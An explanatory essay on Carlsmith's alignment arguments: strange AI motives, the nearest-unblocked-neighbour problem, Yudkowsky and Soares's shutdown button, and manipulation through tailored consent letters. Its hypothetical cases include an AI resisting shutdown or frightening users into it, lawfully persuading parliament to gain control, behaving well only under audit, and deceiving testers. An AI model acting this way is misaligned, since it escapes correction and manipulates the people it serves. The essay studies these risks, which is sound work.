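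Small errors may matter less in motives of this kind. A program that sorts photographs can have a slightly inaccurate concept of a cat and still be right about nearly every picture, including unfamiliar ones. If it had to find the most catlike image possible, its choice would tend to reflect whatever was wrong with that concept.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the AI merely rejects statements that are not schmonest, it may well behave honestly in the new situations that matter. Two honest people can likewise disagree about strange hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy in an emergency. Where the difference between schmonesty and honesty does affect the AI's behaviour, the AI may act oddly without trying to seize power.

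If this is right, an imitator could act differently from the person it copies in a great many situations and still be safe. The permit AI that learned to refer files with yellow notes is a poor copy of the official, but that mistake gives it no reason to want control of the police. The AI that learned to refuse gifts only while auditors were in the building is more worrying, because its error affects what it does when nobody can stop it.

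### Permitted routes to the same end

A capable planner may find a way round its own inhibitions. If it refuses to lie, it will look for a plan that achieves the same thing without lying, and if it also refuses to break the law, it will look for one that is legal too. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. The table lists three ways the permit AI could keep the treasury, with the same ambition and failure aversion as before. It will choose any route worth more than 40 to it.

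| Route | Chance of success | Inhibition | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge an order from the minister | 90% | 90 | −5 |
| Persuade parliament, using only true statements | 90% | 5 | 80 |
| Persuade a parliament that has independent advisers | 60% | 5 | 35 |

The AI won't forge the order, but it will readily persuade parliament. Searching through many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose the AI's inhibitions wrongly let through 1 per cent of dangerous plans. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 per cent if it considers a single dangerous plan, but over 99 per cent if it considers 500 and the errors are independent.

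Lawful routes to AI takeover are easy to overlook. In a discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, one participant argued that violent or unlawful takeovers were unlikely, but conceded that his argument did not cover a peaceful one, in which people voluntarily hand control to AIs over time.

The LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces the fullest statement of the objection, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it, for instance by changing its goals or shutting it down. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that corrigibility conflicts with intelligence itself, because the thinking that gets an AI past a hard technical obstacle will also get it past its programmers' restrictions.

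Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty with a button that is supposed to switch an AI from following the user's instructions to shutting down cleanly. An AI that cares only about following instructions will stop people from pressing the button, since it would follow fewer instructions afterwards. Suppose a programmer instead scores the AI on following instructions if nobody presses the button, and on shutting down cleanly if somebody does. If the AI expects 10 points from working and 6 from shutting down, it will still stop people from pressing the button. The programmer can rescale the shutdown score so that both are worth 10, which makes the AI indifferent. But if it then has a setback and expects only 7 points from working, it will want someone to press the button, and may frighten the user into doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, held workshops on the problem with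 mathematicians, who found no good solution.

Carlsmith agrees that permitted routes are one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is giving each inhibition the right weight. If an AI's aversion to lying is too weak, a big enough gain from lying will outweigh it. If it is too strong, the AI may become so averse to saying anything false that it is useless.

But he denies that either problem comes from the AI being strange. An AI with ideal human morals and a strong wish to improve the world would also look for an honest, lawful way to gain power, and if enough routes were open, it would find one. Making the AI more human-like would not help. He proposes reducing the number of routes and making each less certain to succeed, as parliament's advisers do in the last row of the table. Less then depends on inhibition, because failure aversion and satisfaction also help restrain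 the AI.

He also thinks that research on problems like the button has concentrated too much on agents that maximise one fixed score, which an agent that judges actions doesn't do. A common worry is that an agent that judges actions would be inconsistent, so others could exploit it, for example by getting it to pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it began. Carlsmith answers that it can rank its options consistently at every moment even if its ranking changes over time, and that any remaining inconsistency may do little harm. However, this only shows that a corrigible agent is possible. Nobody has described one precisely enough for a programmer to know what to train for, which the workshops were trying to do.

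Carlsmith's remedy also depends on how capable the AI is. People may be able to block most routes open to an AI that is somewhat better than they are at research, but a superintelligence would probably have thousands that nobody had thought of. He mostly has the weaker AI in mind, and hopes it would help make a superintelligence safe. He thinks relying on a superintelligence to reject power despite its strange drives might work, but he calls it extremely dangerous and wants people to find an alternative first. So he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more about superintelligence than about the AIs that come before it.

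One of his readers doubted that training could produce deep inhibitions. The reader argued that people follow moral rules largely because their brains reward them for thinking well of their own conduct, whereas developers mostly train AIs to get results. An AI trained this way would have only a shallow aversion to lying, added to a planner with other goals, and the planner would treat an order to stop as another obstacle. If the reader is right, this supports Wyeth's case for imitation, because a faithful copy of the official would keep her reasons for being honest.

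### Predicting a strange mind

Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. For example, if we knew that a program recognised cats as people do, we could be more confident about how it would label a new picture. The uncertainty matters most when developers move an AI from tests in which rebellion could not succeed to real work in which it might, because they may not get a second chance if they have misjudged it.

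He suggests two ways to make that step smaller. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no chance of rebelling, then test it thoroughly before giving it real power. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though an AI would gain new abilities and new opportunities at the same moment, which is a much bigger change. Developers could also keep training an AI on a random sample of its real work. If people check 5 per cent of the treasury's decisions and the AI can't tell which, the other 95 per cent are no different from the cases it is training on. This would work well for routine payments, but less well for a decision that the treasury faces once in a century, which may never have come up in the sample.

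The reader also objects that AIs that care about reward might behave well only while people can control them. Carlsmith treats deliberate deception as a separate problem that developers must solve first, and says that strange drives are one way it could arise. His comparison with sorting photographs therefore applies only to an AI that isn't trying to mislead its testers, since image classifiers don't hide how they will sort new photographs.

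### Extending a concept to a new case

Recognising that stealing the treasury is wrong doesn't require subtle judgement. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith considers decisions that do require it, and thinks likeness to humans matters more for those.

Philosophers often test a general account of a concept, such as knowledge, against particular cases. When the two conflict, they revise the account or change their minds about the case, until the account and their judgements fit together as well as possible. They call the result reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith sees this process as a way of generalising from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, which AIs will have to do constantly.

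There may be no objectively correct way to develop our concepts. Two people could start with the same moral views, develop them differently and end up disagreeing about whether scientists may experiment on pigs. We might still care a great deal that an AI develops our concepts as we would, even if our way of doing so is an accident of human psychology. Carlsmith therefore speaks of "human-like" philosophy and leaves open whether it is also correct.

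Suppose a new road needs the agreement of half the people who live beside it, and the permit official has always sent everyone the same letter. Two rules for valid consent fit everything the official has ever done. Under the first, consent is valid if nobody lied to the person or threatened her. The second also requires that whoever asked did not control her answer.

| How the office got a yes | First rule | Second rule |
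|---|---|---|
| It sent an accurate standard letter | Valid | Valid |
| It lied about the noise | Invalid | Invalid |
| It threatened to raise her taxes | Invalid | Invalid |
| It predicted which true letter would persuade her, and sent that one | Valid | Invalid |

The last case never came up for the official because she couldn't predict her neighbours that well, but the AI can. Suppose that of 200 residents, 30 would agree and 20 would refuse whatever the letter said, and the other 150 would decide based on the wording. The AI sends each of those 150 a true letter that will get a yes. Under the first rule, 180 people have consented and the road goes ahead, but under the second only 30 have, so it doesn't.

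Carlsmith's own example is manipulation. He thinks that it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and that our ideas about where persuasion becomes manipulation are badly underdeveloped. An AI can't always settle the matter by asking someone, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. The question can also be manipulative. An AI that asks the official whether personal letters are acceptable may know which true description of them will make her agree. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would largely avoid this last problem by leaving the decision to her, but she would still have to understand what she was deciding.

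He warns against exaggerating how often so much is at stake, since people make philosophical mistakes all the time without disaster. There may be no answer to whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, and the features that make it a borderline case may also make it matter less.

### What an imitator would have to copy

Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do human-like philosophy from being disposed to do it. A superintelligence would know how people would extend the idea of consent, so he expects the harder task will be getting it to act on that knowledge. An imitator seems to have an advantage here, because its output is already a prediction of what a person would do.

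But the official may not have an answer yet. She has never thought about personal letters, and might accept them at first and reject them after a month of discussing them. Minimising log-loss would push a model to match whatever she would say when asked. Carlsmith wants the conclusions that people would endorse after reflection, so an imitator would need to copy how she changes her mind as well as what she currently thinks. He suggests training AIs on good examples of people extending a concept while making a real decision, which academic papers seldom record. The people in those examples could not predict their neighbours much better than she can.

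The copying still wouldn't have to be perfect. An AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty and a slightly inhuman way of developing it ("schmilosophy") could be honest wherever it mattered. But Carlsmith thinks there is less room for error in cases like manipulation, where even recognising the right answer takes fine judgement. These cases limit his earlier essay's argument.

People would not all agree with the official either. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to that of whose values it should have, and doesn't try to answer it. Wei Dai replied that this left out a serious difficulty, which is that people disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on everybody, have AIs reproduce the whole range of traditions, or look for a compromise, and Dai found none of these acceptable.

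If 60 per cent of people in the road example would adopt the first rule on reflection, an AI that reproduced the whole range of human responses at matching frequencies would approve about six out of ten identical roads and reject the other four. Hardly anyone would defend that as a policy, whichever rule they preferred.

Another reader thought it might be a philosophical mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, and cited philosophers who reject the method. A third pointed out that humans also produced the Aztec worldview, so a way of thinking can be human-like and still horrify most people alive today.

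Carlsmith would put off as much of this as possible by first building AIs that don't rebel, then using them to work out how to make later AIs reason more like people. He admits that the problem of manipulation can't wait, because the AIs helping with that research could probably manipulate the researchers. Dai worries that AIs may overtake people in most fields while their philosophy lags behind or becomes distorted, and that by then it could be too late to stop. No experiment can show that a philosophical conclusion is right, and he doesn't think human judges can safely test an AI that is better than they are at finding answers they will approve. He later noticed one narrow way to avoid this outcome, which is for the AIs to realise that they are bad at philosophy and see why that is a reason to pause, but he expects them to lack that insight too unless someone works on it.

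If an imitator could predict its readers no better than the official can, the problem of the letters would not arise, because the imitator would not know which wording would persuade each reader. Developers who want an AI with more than human ability will have to decide what should count as consent before it starts writing to people.
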